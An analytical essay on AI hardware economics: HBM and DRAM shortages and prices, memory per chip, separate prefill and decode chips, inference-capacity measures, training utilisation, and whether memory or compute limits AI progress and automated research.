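The price of HBM probably rose, but not by enough. Ma and Patterson find that its cost per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose by a factor of 1.35 from 2023 to 2025. They cite a 2024 report from the bank Citi, so the 2025 figure was presumably a forecast. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that early deals for 2026 set the price of HBM3E, then the main type, well below its 2025 level. Supply tightened only in the third quarter of 2025.

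If HBM's relative price rose 1.35×, its share would have reached only 59% even at σ = 0. Reaching 63% would require a σ of about −0.5, which is impossible. Measurement error could explain the discrepancy, since Epoch's ranges for HBM's own cost mean relative spending could have risen anywhere from 1.2× to 2.2×. But a change in the weights is more likely.

Designers were adding memory to their chips throughout this period. An H100 has 80 GB for its one large processor die, while a B300 has 288 GB for two, or 1.8 times as much per die. A B200 has 1.2 times as much per die as an H100. Spending on HBM per dollar of logic rose by a factor of only 1.3, so the added memory could explain the whole increase without any rise in HBM prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) also attributes HBM's growing share to the larger memories of newer chips.

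Designers had good reasons to add memory that were unrelated to its price. Long contexts, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models all need more of it. In the formula, this is a rise in HBM's weight α, which has the same effect on spending as a price increase when σ is below 1.

The shortage makes the shares even harder to interpret. In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM but only about 12% of its most advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, but getting more HBM required new production capacity, and some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines. When suppliers have sold out, buyers may receive less than they would have bought at that price. The shares are consistent with strong complementarity, but we can't identify σ from them.

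### Why HBM ran short

HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) come from the same production lines. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* reports that HBM takes roughly three times the wafer area of DDR5, the usual server memory, for the same capacity. One HBM3E die can deliver 256 GB/s, compared with about 8 GB/s for a DDR5 die, because it has many more banks of cells working in parallel. The wiring for those banks takes up extra area.

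Micron has an interest in explaining why its products are expensive, but other estimates support its figure. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) puts HBM at 22% of DRAM wafers and 9% of DRAM bits at the end of 2026, which implies that HBM uses 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM.

Each wafer that memory makers switch from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) removes about three times as much ordinary DRAM from the market as it adds in HBM. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58 to 63% in the second and 13 to 18% in the third. Together, these increases multiplied the price by about 3.5 in nine months.

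HBM prices reacted more slowly because suppliers set them in annual contracts. TrendForce estimates that since early 2026 a wafer of DDR5 server memory has brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. HBM uses three times the wafer area per bit, so it has to sell for about three times as much per bit to match DDR5's revenue per wafer, and for more than that to cover the cost of stacking. Memory makers are now using the threat of moving wafers back to DDR5 as leverage in negotiations for 2027.

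TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027, from $1.74 to $3.84 per gigabit (Kwon, 2026, *Could Samsung's HBM Take First Place Next Year?*). August forecasts were lower, at 79% from UBS and more than 50% from other analysts (TrendForce, 2026). At TrendForce's average prices, the 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin chip would cost about $4,000 in 2026 and $8,800 in 2027.

The forecast increase disappears when the price is measured per unit of bandwidth. The B300 and Rubin both have 288 GB of memory, but the B300's delivers 8 TB/s and the Rubin's delivers 19.2 TB/s. The B300's memory costs about $500 per TB/s at the average price for 2026, and the Rubin's costs about $460 at the much higher average for 2027. Part of the forecast increase comes from the switch to faster memory, so a buyer who mainly needs bandwidth may pay roughly the same for it as before, while a buyer who needs capacity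 pays more than twice as much.

### Less memory on each chip

NVIDIA has responded by reconsidering how much memory its next chip needs. It first announced up to 1 TB of HBM per GPU for Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027. By June 2026, TrendForce expected 384 GB. In August, *NVIDIA Adjusts Specifications over HBM Shortage* (Kwon, 2026) relayed a report that NVIDIA was testing samples with 256 GB and 192 GB, both less than a Rubin has today.

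The simplest way to cut the memory on each GPU is to use stacks of 8 DRAM dies instead of 12. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) describes this as a choice between more memory on each GPU and more GPUs to sell. With the same supply of DRAM dies, NVIDIA could build 1.5 times as many GPUs. Together they would have the same total memory but 1.5 times the arithmetic throughput. Their total bandwidth would also be 1.5 times as high, because a stack's bandwidth depends on the number and speed of its data pins, not its height.

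Shorter stacks cost more per gigabyte because each still needs a base die to handle its signals. *Average HBM Price to Jump 121% Next Year* (Park, 2026) reports that TrendForce puts the difference at 10 to 20%. A stack with a third less capacity would then be 20 to 27% cheaper, and a dollar of HBM would buy 25 to 36% more bandwidth. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Shrinks* reports that SemiAnalysis thinks this is the main reason for the change, because inference is limited more by the cost of bandwidth than by the cost of capacity.

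The earlier calculation for a 70-billion-weight model supports this for large groups of chips. Doubling memory capacity raised throughput by only 6% on eight H100s but almost fivefold on one, so smaller memories would reduce throughput most where a model barely fits. Li (2026) expects that cloud companies may have to rethink how many GPUs they need for large models (*Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*). A model with 2 TB of weights would need at least six GPUs with 384 GB each, or eight with 256 GB.

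Rubin Ultra is also a better test of σ than the spending shares, because it shows designers changing a plan in response to a price. If HBM becomes 2.2 times as expensive relative to everything else and NVIDIA uses a third less of it per chip, σ between memory capacity and the other parts is about 0.5. NVIDIA would still spend almost 50% more on HBM per chip. This estimate is very rough. The price forecast partly reflects newer and faster memory, other parts are getting more expensive too, and NVIDIA may be cutting capacity because it can't get enough HBM at any price. TrendForce also mentions doubts about when the 12-die version of the next HBM generation will be ready.

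### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Another response is to stop putting expensive memory on chips for work that benefits little from it, such as prefill. Many operators already run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, so they could buy a different chip for each.

*SPAD* simulated this with chips based on the H100. Its prefill chip has larger matrix units and uses GDDR, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. It was 8% faster than the H100 at prefill and cost 52% less. The decode chip, which has less computing power, decoded almost as fast as the H100 and had a 28% lower power rating. On traffic recorded from chatbot and coding services, clusters that combined the two chips matched the performance of H100 clusters and cost 19 to 41% less.

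The savings depend on how well the chips match the workload. Halving the number of processor cores slowed decode by 22% in simulations at a batch size of 64, where the roofline model would predict no change. Real chips don't overlap calculation and memory reads perfectly, and the cores also have to issue the requests that keep memory busy. Designers who remove too much arithmetic capacity would also lose decode speed.

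Splitting the phases also requires sending each KV cache from one group of machines to the other. For the 8,192-token prompt in the earlier example, the cache is 1.34 GB. *SPAD* assumes 50 GB/s of network bandwidth per chip, so eight chips could send the cache in about 3 ms. Prefill takes 78 ms, so the transfer adds little delay.

A larger risk is that the mix of prefill and decode changes after an operator has bought the chips. If most of each prompt is already in the cache, a cluster designed for long new prompts has too many prefill chips. Both of *SPAD*'s chip designs can run either phase, and the mixed clusters were still 11 to 43% cheaper in simulations after the models and workloads changed. But those simulations cover only the cost of hardware. A chip maker would also have to pay for designing two chips instead of one and writing software for both.

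In September 2025, NVIDIA announced a prefill chip along these lines, the Rubin CPX, which has 128 GB of GDDR7 memory instead of HBM. For decode, it turned to Groq, which makes SRAM-based chips, and licensed its technology at the end of 2025. Kwon describes the deal as a roundabout takeover.

HBM and SRAM suit different tasks. A Rubin takes 15 ms to read all 288 GB of its HBM once, so when its memory is full, each user gets at most 67 tokens per second. A Groq 3 chip can read its 500 MB of SRAM in about 3 microseconds at the 150 TB/s that NVIDIA lists, so users could get answers much faster if the delays between chips were short enough. But it takes 576 Groq chips to hold as much data as one Rubin, and long conversations fill SRAM too quickly. SRAM therefore makes most sense for customers who will pay a lot for speed, or for the part of a model that every user shares.

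SRAM chips also ease the HBM shortage slightly, because they need logic wafers instead. Kwon quotes an analyst who expects Samsung's chip factories to make more SRAM chips. These factories also give NVIDIA a source of logic besides TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and is struggling to meet demand.

### Other kinds of memory

Operators can move KV caches out of HBM and into ordinary server memory, but only while the caches are idle. A DDR5 module delivers 51 GB/s, so reading the 1.34 GB cache from the earlier example would take 26 ms for every new token. One HBM4 stack could read it in less than 1 ms. While an agent waits for a web page, the system can store its cache in DDR5 and copy it back to HBM once, when the page arrives.

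Ordinary DRAM can replace some HBM inside a data centre, but both use the same supply of wafers, and in 2026 ordinary DRAM also became scarce. TrendForce reports that NVIDIA halved the ordinary low-power memory on its next Vera Rubin modules because it expects supply to stay tight through 2027. It also reports that cloud companies had already reduced the memory in their servers.

High-bandwidth flash would use a different kind of memory cell. SanDisk proposed stacking flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM, and SK Hynix later joined the project. Ma and Patterson give these approximate figures for one stack:

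| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (GB) | 512 | 48 |
| Read bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,638 | 1,638 |
| Power (watts) | under 80 | 40 |
| Read delay | microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read (bytes) | 4,096 | 32 |

Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it can't hold KV caches, which grow with every token. It could hold model weights, which don't change during inference, or large collections of documents that change slowly.

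Flash would make it cheaper to store a very large model, but not to read one quickly. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek V3's roughly 700 billion weights would fit in two flash stacks instead of fifteen HBM4 stacks. The model reads about 37 GB for each token, which would take 11 ms from the two flash stacks, ignoring their longer delays, and 1.5 ms from the fifteen HBM4 stacks. Flash can also run short. Gartner (2026) expects revenue from ordinary flash to grow by 372% in 2026.

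Stacking the processor and memory vertically would increase bandwidth more directly. HBM's connections have to fit along the processor's edge, but vertical connections can use its whole surface. Ma and Patterson describe a modest version that puts the arithmetic in the base die of an HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power used to move data by a factor of two to three. A custom design with denser connections could also raise bandwidth.

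Heat is the main difficulty, because a stack has less surface for cooling. Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic at a lower clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic. A designer would thus give up arithmetic to get bandwidth, which is impossible on a finished chip. Such a chip would do poorly at prefill, so it would probably work best alongside a separate prefill chip.

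### Will memory keep taking a larger share?

One interpretation is that the shortage is an example of Baumol's cost disease, and that memory will take a growing share of the budget. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending rises by 50%. If that forecast is right, spending on memory would more than double in 2027, and spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall by about 9%.

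Most of the additional spending on HBM would pay for higher prices. In *Goldman Sachs Memory Expert Session*, Xu says TrendForce expects HBM revenue to grow by more than 230% in 2027, to over $200 billion. With prices up about 2.2×, the amount of memory would grow only about 1.5×.

Gartner's forecast is much less dramatic, with memory rising from 27% of all chip revenue in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but then only to 55% in 2027, as revenue from other chips rises 20%. Gartner also counts chips for phones, cars and other products, so both forecasts could be right if cloud companies bought a much larger share of the world's memory. Still, a fall in cloud companies' spending on things other than memory is hard to reconcile with a 20% rise in sales of other chips.

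High prices may instead end the shortage by attracting investment. SK Hynix plans to double its memory production capacity within five years. AI companies and cloud providers are also signing three- to five-year supply agreements, which cover up to 70% of memory makers' capacity, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). These contracts make it safer to build factories. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) already warns that overcapacity could follow.

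New factories take time, however, and Xu reports that a lack of clean-room space and long waits for equipment will prevent a substantial increase in DRAM supply before 2028. Price rises may slow sooner. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that ordinary DRAM prices will rise 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 and no more than 5% a quarter by late 2027. Prices would still be very high.

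Until then, memory makers can increase HBM supply mainly by taking wafers from other products, which resembles the movement of workers in Baumol's model. TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 30% at the end of 2027. Even if memory makers then stopped making all other DRAM, HBM's share could grow only another 3.3×.

A lack of factory capacity seems to explain the 2026 jump in memory prices better than Baumol's disease, which would attribute it to slow progress in HBM technology. Baumol's argument predicts that HBM, which is harder to make, should become more expensive relative to ordinary memory. But in January 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices would rise much more than HBM prices that year, and ordinary DRAM prices then rose far beyond those forecasts.

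The years before the shortage fit Baumol's argument better. From 2022 to 2025, ordinary DDR4 memory became 46% cheaper per gigabyte and 55% cheaper per unit of bandwidth, while HBM became more expensive by both measures. Ma and Patterson attribute HBM's rising cost to the growing difficulty of making taller and denser stacks, and expect the two trends to keep diverging after the shortage.

New factories can bring prices back down toward the cost of production, but this would be a one-time gain. If HBM fell from $3.84 back to $1.74 per gigabit, buyers would get 2.2 times as much memory per dollar. After that, HBM would take a growing share of spending again unless its cost fell as fast as the cost of arithmetic, or engineers kept reducing the memory each token needs.

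## Have delivered capacity and capability grown at the pace of the slowest input?

The useful output of AI hardware seems to have grown faster than its FLOP/s over the past year. Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6× in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6×. If memory and links were holding the hardware back, its useful output should have grown more slowly than its FLOP/s.

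### The Inference Performance Index

The 4.6× comes from combining chip sales with a new measure of what each chip can do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index models how much of a fixed AI-agent workload each chip can handle, in units of one GB300, a B300 that NVIDIA installs in racks of 72 linked GPUs. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has about 25 times the agentic capacity of an H100 on this index, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s.

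A GB300 therefore has ten times as much agentic capacity per FLOP/s, and a change in the mix of chips could explain the whole result. If the world had only these two chips, and the GB300's share of total FLOP/s rose from 30% to 62% in a year, average capacity per FLOP/s would rise 1.8×, which is the ratio of 4.6× to 2.6×.

No single input improved by close to 25-fold. Compared with an H100, a GB300 has 3.6 times the memory capacity, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and twice the link bandwidth. The largest increase was in the number of chips that share fast links, which went from 8 to 72. In Leontief's formula, output can't grow faster than whichever input was scarce at the start, so the formula must be incomplete.

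Growth in memory per chip probably understates growth in delivered capacity, because users' KV caches can use only the memory and time left over from the model's weights. Kimi K2.6, the open model used as an example in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), has a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which leaves 17.5 GB per chip for caches. A rack of GB300s has 20.7 TB, which leaves 281 GB per chip. Memory per chip rose 3.6× between the two, while the room for caches rose 16×.

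Reading time works in the same way. The eight H100s need 18.7 ms to read the weights once, and the rack needs 0.9 ms. If the operator promises each user a certain speed, the chips can spend only the rest of each step on caches. The table shows how many gigabytes of cache each chip can serve, assuming that every step reads all the weights and ignoring arithmetic and delays between chips:

| Speed per user (tokens per second) | H100, groups of 8 | B300, groups of 8 | GB300, groups of 72 | GB300 relative to H100 |
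|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 17.5 | 166 | 222 | 13× |
| 50 | 4.5 | 98 | 153 | 34× |
| 60 | 0 | 71 | 126 | no limit |

These ratios are in the same range as the index's 25×, and they come from inputs that improved two- to fourfold. They also depend heavily on the assumed model size and serving speed. At 60 tokens per second, the H100s can't serve Kimi K2.6 at all, so the GB300's advantage is infinite. For a smaller model with 70 GB of weights, the advantage at 35 tokens per second is only about 3×. The 4.6× growth rate therefore applies to large models served at high speeds, and a chatbot company with a small model would have seen much less growth.

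The benefit of larger groups depends on the same choices. A GB300 in a rack of 72 scores about 1.9 times as high on the index as a B300 in a server of eight, although the two have nearly identical processors. In the table, the ratio is 1.3 at 35 tokens per second and 1.8 at 60.

Gains of this kind are hard to repeat. Kimi's weights take up only 2% of the memory in the GB300 rack, so doubling the memory again would only slightly more than double the room for caches. Capacity growth should then slow toward the hardware's growth rate, unless developers switch to much larger models whose weights again take up a large share of the memory.

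Six months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4× a year. It estimated that the world's arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4× a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1×, and reasoned that the slower input, arithmetic, would determine growth in the long run. The gap between the two rates probably reflects the way Epoch counted.

Epoch based this estimate on a roofline model. Suppose a rack of 72 GB200s, the version before the GB300, handles B requests at once, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. The rack needs about 1.5 × B ms for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B ms for memory traffic. Memory is therefore the limit up to about 870 simultaneous requests, and arithmetic is the limit beyond that.

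Agents differ from this example because they reuse most of their context. If the cache already held 95% of each prompt, arithmetic would take about 0.55 × B ms, and the crossover would move from 870 requests to roughly 17,000. FLOP/s therefore matter much less for agents. Epoch's earlier estimate also started from racks of 72, so it left out the gain from replacing H100 servers with those racks. Both differences help explain why the later estimate is higher.

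### Measured gains between chip generations

The index is a model, so it needs checking against measured performance. For training, the usual source is MLPerf, a benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons. In June 2025, NVIDIA's GB200s trained the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 about 2.2 times as fast as the same number of H100s. Their peak 8-bit arithmetic rate was 2.5 times as high, so most of the increase in peak arithmetic became faster training, as the roofline model predicts.

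By November 2025, GB300s were more than four times as fast as H100s on the same task. Much of the additional gain came from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. A GB300's 4-bit peak is 15 quadrillion FLOP/s, 7.6 times the H100's 8-bit peak, so a good part of the advertised improvement did not make the task run faster.

Gains in agentic inference are far larger. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can run at once while meeting speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. Per megawatt, the ratio is 24. The GB300 has only about twice the H200's memory capacity and 1.7 times its bandwidth, though the H200 already has much more memory than the H100.

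At 1.4 agents per chip, a server of eight H200s runs about 11 agents. We would expect a number this low from hardware near the point where the model's weights take up nearly all the available memory or time. A small improvement in the H200's result would greatly change the ratio between the GB300 and the H200. NVIDIA puts the GB300's advantage per megawatt at 15 to 80 times, depending on the model.

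NVIDIA also advertises that Vera Rubin, its rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, delivers up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. A Rubin GPU has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a GB300 and the same memory capacity. The ratio of 30 applies at one high speed and mostly shows that the GB300 is near its limit there.

MLPerf Endpoints, MLCommons' new inference benchmark, publishes results for a range of loads. In the figures that Nexithon Technologies quotes, a Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per user. With five requests, the same type of system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. Total throughput on the same hardware can therefore differ 60-fold depending on load, so a comparison of two generations means little unless it states the speed per user.

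Comparing the GB200 and GB300 comes closest to a controlled test. Both come in racks of 72 chips with 576 TB/s of total memory bandwidth, but the GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic throughput and 1.54 times the memory capacity. In *InferenceX*, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, the GB300 processed only 17% more tokens per second per chip than the GB200 (16,586 against 14,234), on a model with 744 billion weights at 135 tokens per second per user.

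In the weighted-average formula for growth, that result gives arithmetic and memory capacity a combined weight of about 38%, and the inputs that didn't change, such as memory bandwidth and link speed, the other 62%. The GB200 was also 7% cheaper per token, so a buyer with this workload would have paid more for the extra arithmetic and memory capacity than it was worth. This is good evidence of complementarity at one moment, though it covers one model at one speed, and the software may not have been equally well tuned for both chips.

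### How much of the gain is software?

Software can change these results more than a new generation of chips does. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes an AI system that rewrote the program for running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. Peak throughput rose to three times that of vLLM, a widely used serving program, and exceeded all comparable published GB300 results. doubleAI sells this service, and vLLM may not be the strongest baseline. Still, the threefold gain required no change to the chips, while moving from a GB200 to a GB300 in the example above brought a 17% gain.

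The test was AgentX, which Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) presented in August as an addition to InferenceX. It replays coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens, in which more than 95% of the prompt tokens are already in the cache. Older benchmarks used fixed prompts of 1,000 or 8,000 tokens, so engineers had tuned their programs for traffic that no longer dominated. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements to open-source serving software that engineers have made using AgentX as a guide.

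In one test, cheap storage made up for a shortage of memory capacity on expensive GPUs. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding-agent sessions on eight B300s for eight hours. Adding a shared pool of flash storage for KV caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7×. Without the pool, 60% of the prefill work repeated context that the system had already processed, according to Nexithon Technologies. The GPUs repeated this work because they had too little memory to keep all the caches.

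Comparisons between generations mix software gains with hardware gains, because engineers write their best new software for the newest chips. This probably exaggerates how much of the progress in agentic inference comes from chips. A cleaner test would run current software on old hardware, with the same model and number format, but few published results do this.

### Idle arithmetic

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Low utilisation suggests that something other than arithmetic is scarce. If slow memory or links were increasingly limiting training, utilisation would fall with each chip generation.

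Model FLOPs utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a training run uses, hasn't fallen in the published figures for large runs. The 2022 PaLM paper, which introduced the measure, calculated 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3, trained on V100s, and 46% for Google's PaLM, trained on TPU v4s. Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, trained on H100s in 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 44% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Over this period, the ridge point of NVIDIA's chips, which is the arithmetic per byte of memory traffic needed to reach peak speed, roughly doubled. Training did enough arithmetic per byte to absorb the change, and engineers got better at overlapping communication with calculation.

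Delivered speed falls further short of peak arithmetic with narrower number formats. DeepSeek-V3 used only about 20% of the H800's 8-bit peak, and in the 4-bit training results above, speed rose by a little over half as much as peak arithmetic.

Utilization varies much more during inference. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 benchmark runs and concluded that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic when arithmetic is the limit, and 30% of their peak bandwidth when memory is. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time that the chips spend communicating. At these rates, a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with short prompts would generate about 400,000 output tokens per second. Each output token comes with eight prompt tokens, and each of the nine uses 32 billion weights, so the rack would be using about 32% of its 4-bit peak, not counting attention. That utilization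 is respectable, and most of it comes from prefill, the processing of prompt tokens.

Each token in a fixed workload needs the same number of FLOPs, so capacity per FLOP/s is proportional to utilisation. Li's result therefore implies that average utilisation on agentic inference rose about 1.8× in a year. H100 servers had left some of their arithmetic capacity idle, and the new racks used a larger share of theirs because they had more memory and links. Because these inputs are complements, improving the scarce ones made output grow faster than FLOP/s that year.

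### From capacity to capability

Both training and inference make AI more capable. Training depends mainly on arithmetic, while inference depends more on memory. But reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, which has them write long answers to practice problems and reinforces what worked. Writing those answers is decode, so a growing part of training also depends on memory.

Developers have increased training compute much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs have grown about 5× a year since 2020, while 8-bit arithmetic per chip has grown about 1.7× a year. Most of the remaining growth came from buying more chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending is growing 4× a year.

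Part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year, while the amount newly installed worldwide rose 2.7× in 2025. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the total would need all of it in about six years, so growth from this source can't continue indefinitely.

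Better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 5× to 10× a year for frontier models. Prices also reflect competition and hardware costs. Arithmetic per dollar improved about 1.5× a year between the P100 and the GB300, so better algorithms and thinner profit margins together account for the remaining factor of roughly 3× to 7× a year.

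Memory bandwidth per dollar rose only about 8% a year over the same period. If hardware as a whole had improved only that fast, it would have contributed 1.08× a year instead of 1.5×. With 3.3× a year from algorithms and margins, the price of a given result would still have fallen 3.6× a year, compared with 5×. Slow memory would have made a large difference over a decade, but it wouldn't have set the overall growth rate.

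This calculation treats the contributions as independent, but they aren't quite. An algorithm that halves the FLOPs per token doesn't help a user whose chips are limited by memory, so how much algorithmic progress helps depends on which input is scarce. Estimates also vary widely with the task. Epoch AI finds that inference prices fall by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the milestone. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* (Gundlach, Lynch and Mertens) applies its method to more benchmarks and finds broadly similar but much noisier results.

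Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens Google processes has grown by about 10× a year, as has the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers. Epoch treats these figures as signs of demand, but they also measure output because they count tokens that providers processed. If hardware capacity grew between 3.4× and 4.6× a year, the remaining two- to threefold growth must have come from smaller models, better software, more reuse of cached prompts or fuller use of existing chips. Tokens from small and large models also differ in value, so growth in tokens doesn't directly measure growth in useful work.

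The type of request matters even more. Epoch estimates that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts that the system has to process from scratch. That 40-fold difference equals three years of growth at 3.4× a year. A shift from chat to agents could therefore cause a shortage even while hardware grows quickly. Epoch expected a "compute crunch" for this reason, and noted that Anthropic had already cut usage limits at busy hours.

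Capability growth has not slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174, above the earlier trend, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released a year later.

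AI capability began improving faster while memory bandwidth per dollar hardly improved. Anyone who believes that the slowest hardware input already sets the pace of AI capability has to explain this. But faster progress doesn't show that memory stopped mattering, since progress might have been faster still with better memory. The acceleration began at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which use far more decode than earlier models and so depend more heavily on memory bandwidth.

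### Research compute and research labour

A similar debate about AI research applies the same economics to research labour and computing power. If AI systems take over AI researchers' work, the supply of research labour could grow enormously. Some forecasters think software would then progress much faster, even without more chips. Others reply that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so experiments would hold back everything else, as concerts do in Baumol's example.

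The dispute depends partly on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and research compute, which is a different quantity from the σ between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. A chip could need its inputs in fixed proportions while a laboratory could easily replace experiments with careful thought, or the other way round, so we can't infer one σ from measurements of the other.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the research elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used the relationship between prices and quantities in the CES formula to estimate how much more compute per researcher a laboratory buys when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

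The two estimates conflict. Measuring compute in the ordinary way gave a σ of about 2.6, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Counting how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a laboratory could run gave a σ of about −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs used in fixed proportions.

With equal weights and fixed compute, a 100-fold increase in research labour would raise the combined research input about 35-fold if σ is 2.6, but would not raise it at all if σ is zero.

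The two measures diverge because frontier models keep growing. If a laboratory's compute grows 4× in a year while the largest training runs grow 5×, it can run 20% fewer experiments at full size. Whether its researchers end up with more or less useful compute depends on how much they can learn from small models.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought had argued earlier in 2025 that compute need not be such a tight limit. More capable researchers could choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and improve the algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs. He also doubted that estimates of σ from ordinary industries would still hold after an enormous increase in labour. These are reasons to expect a higher σ over longer periods, much as chip designers have more freedom than the owner of a finished chip. The counterargument is that some ideas work in small models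 but fail in large ones, so a laboratory can't avoid large-scale tests entirely.

The data can't distinguish between them. There are few observations, from only four companies over ten years, and laboratories bought more compute for reasons besides its price, above all because they discovered that larger models work better. In the CES formula, that discovery raises the weight on compute, and an analyst who holds the weights constant would mistake the change for easy substitution. The same problem arose with HBM's share of chip spending. Whitfill and Anson Ho have since argued that the debate needs experiments. A laboratory could run one by giving some research teams much less compute than others and comparing their progress.

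An AI system that does research generates its work through decode, so automated research labour depends heavily on memory bandwidth, while many of the experiments are training runs that depend on arithmetic. A shortage of bandwidth would therefore limit a laboratory's research labour before it limited its experiments. The laboratory could respond by moving chips from experiments to research labour, and how much that helped would depend on both elasticities.
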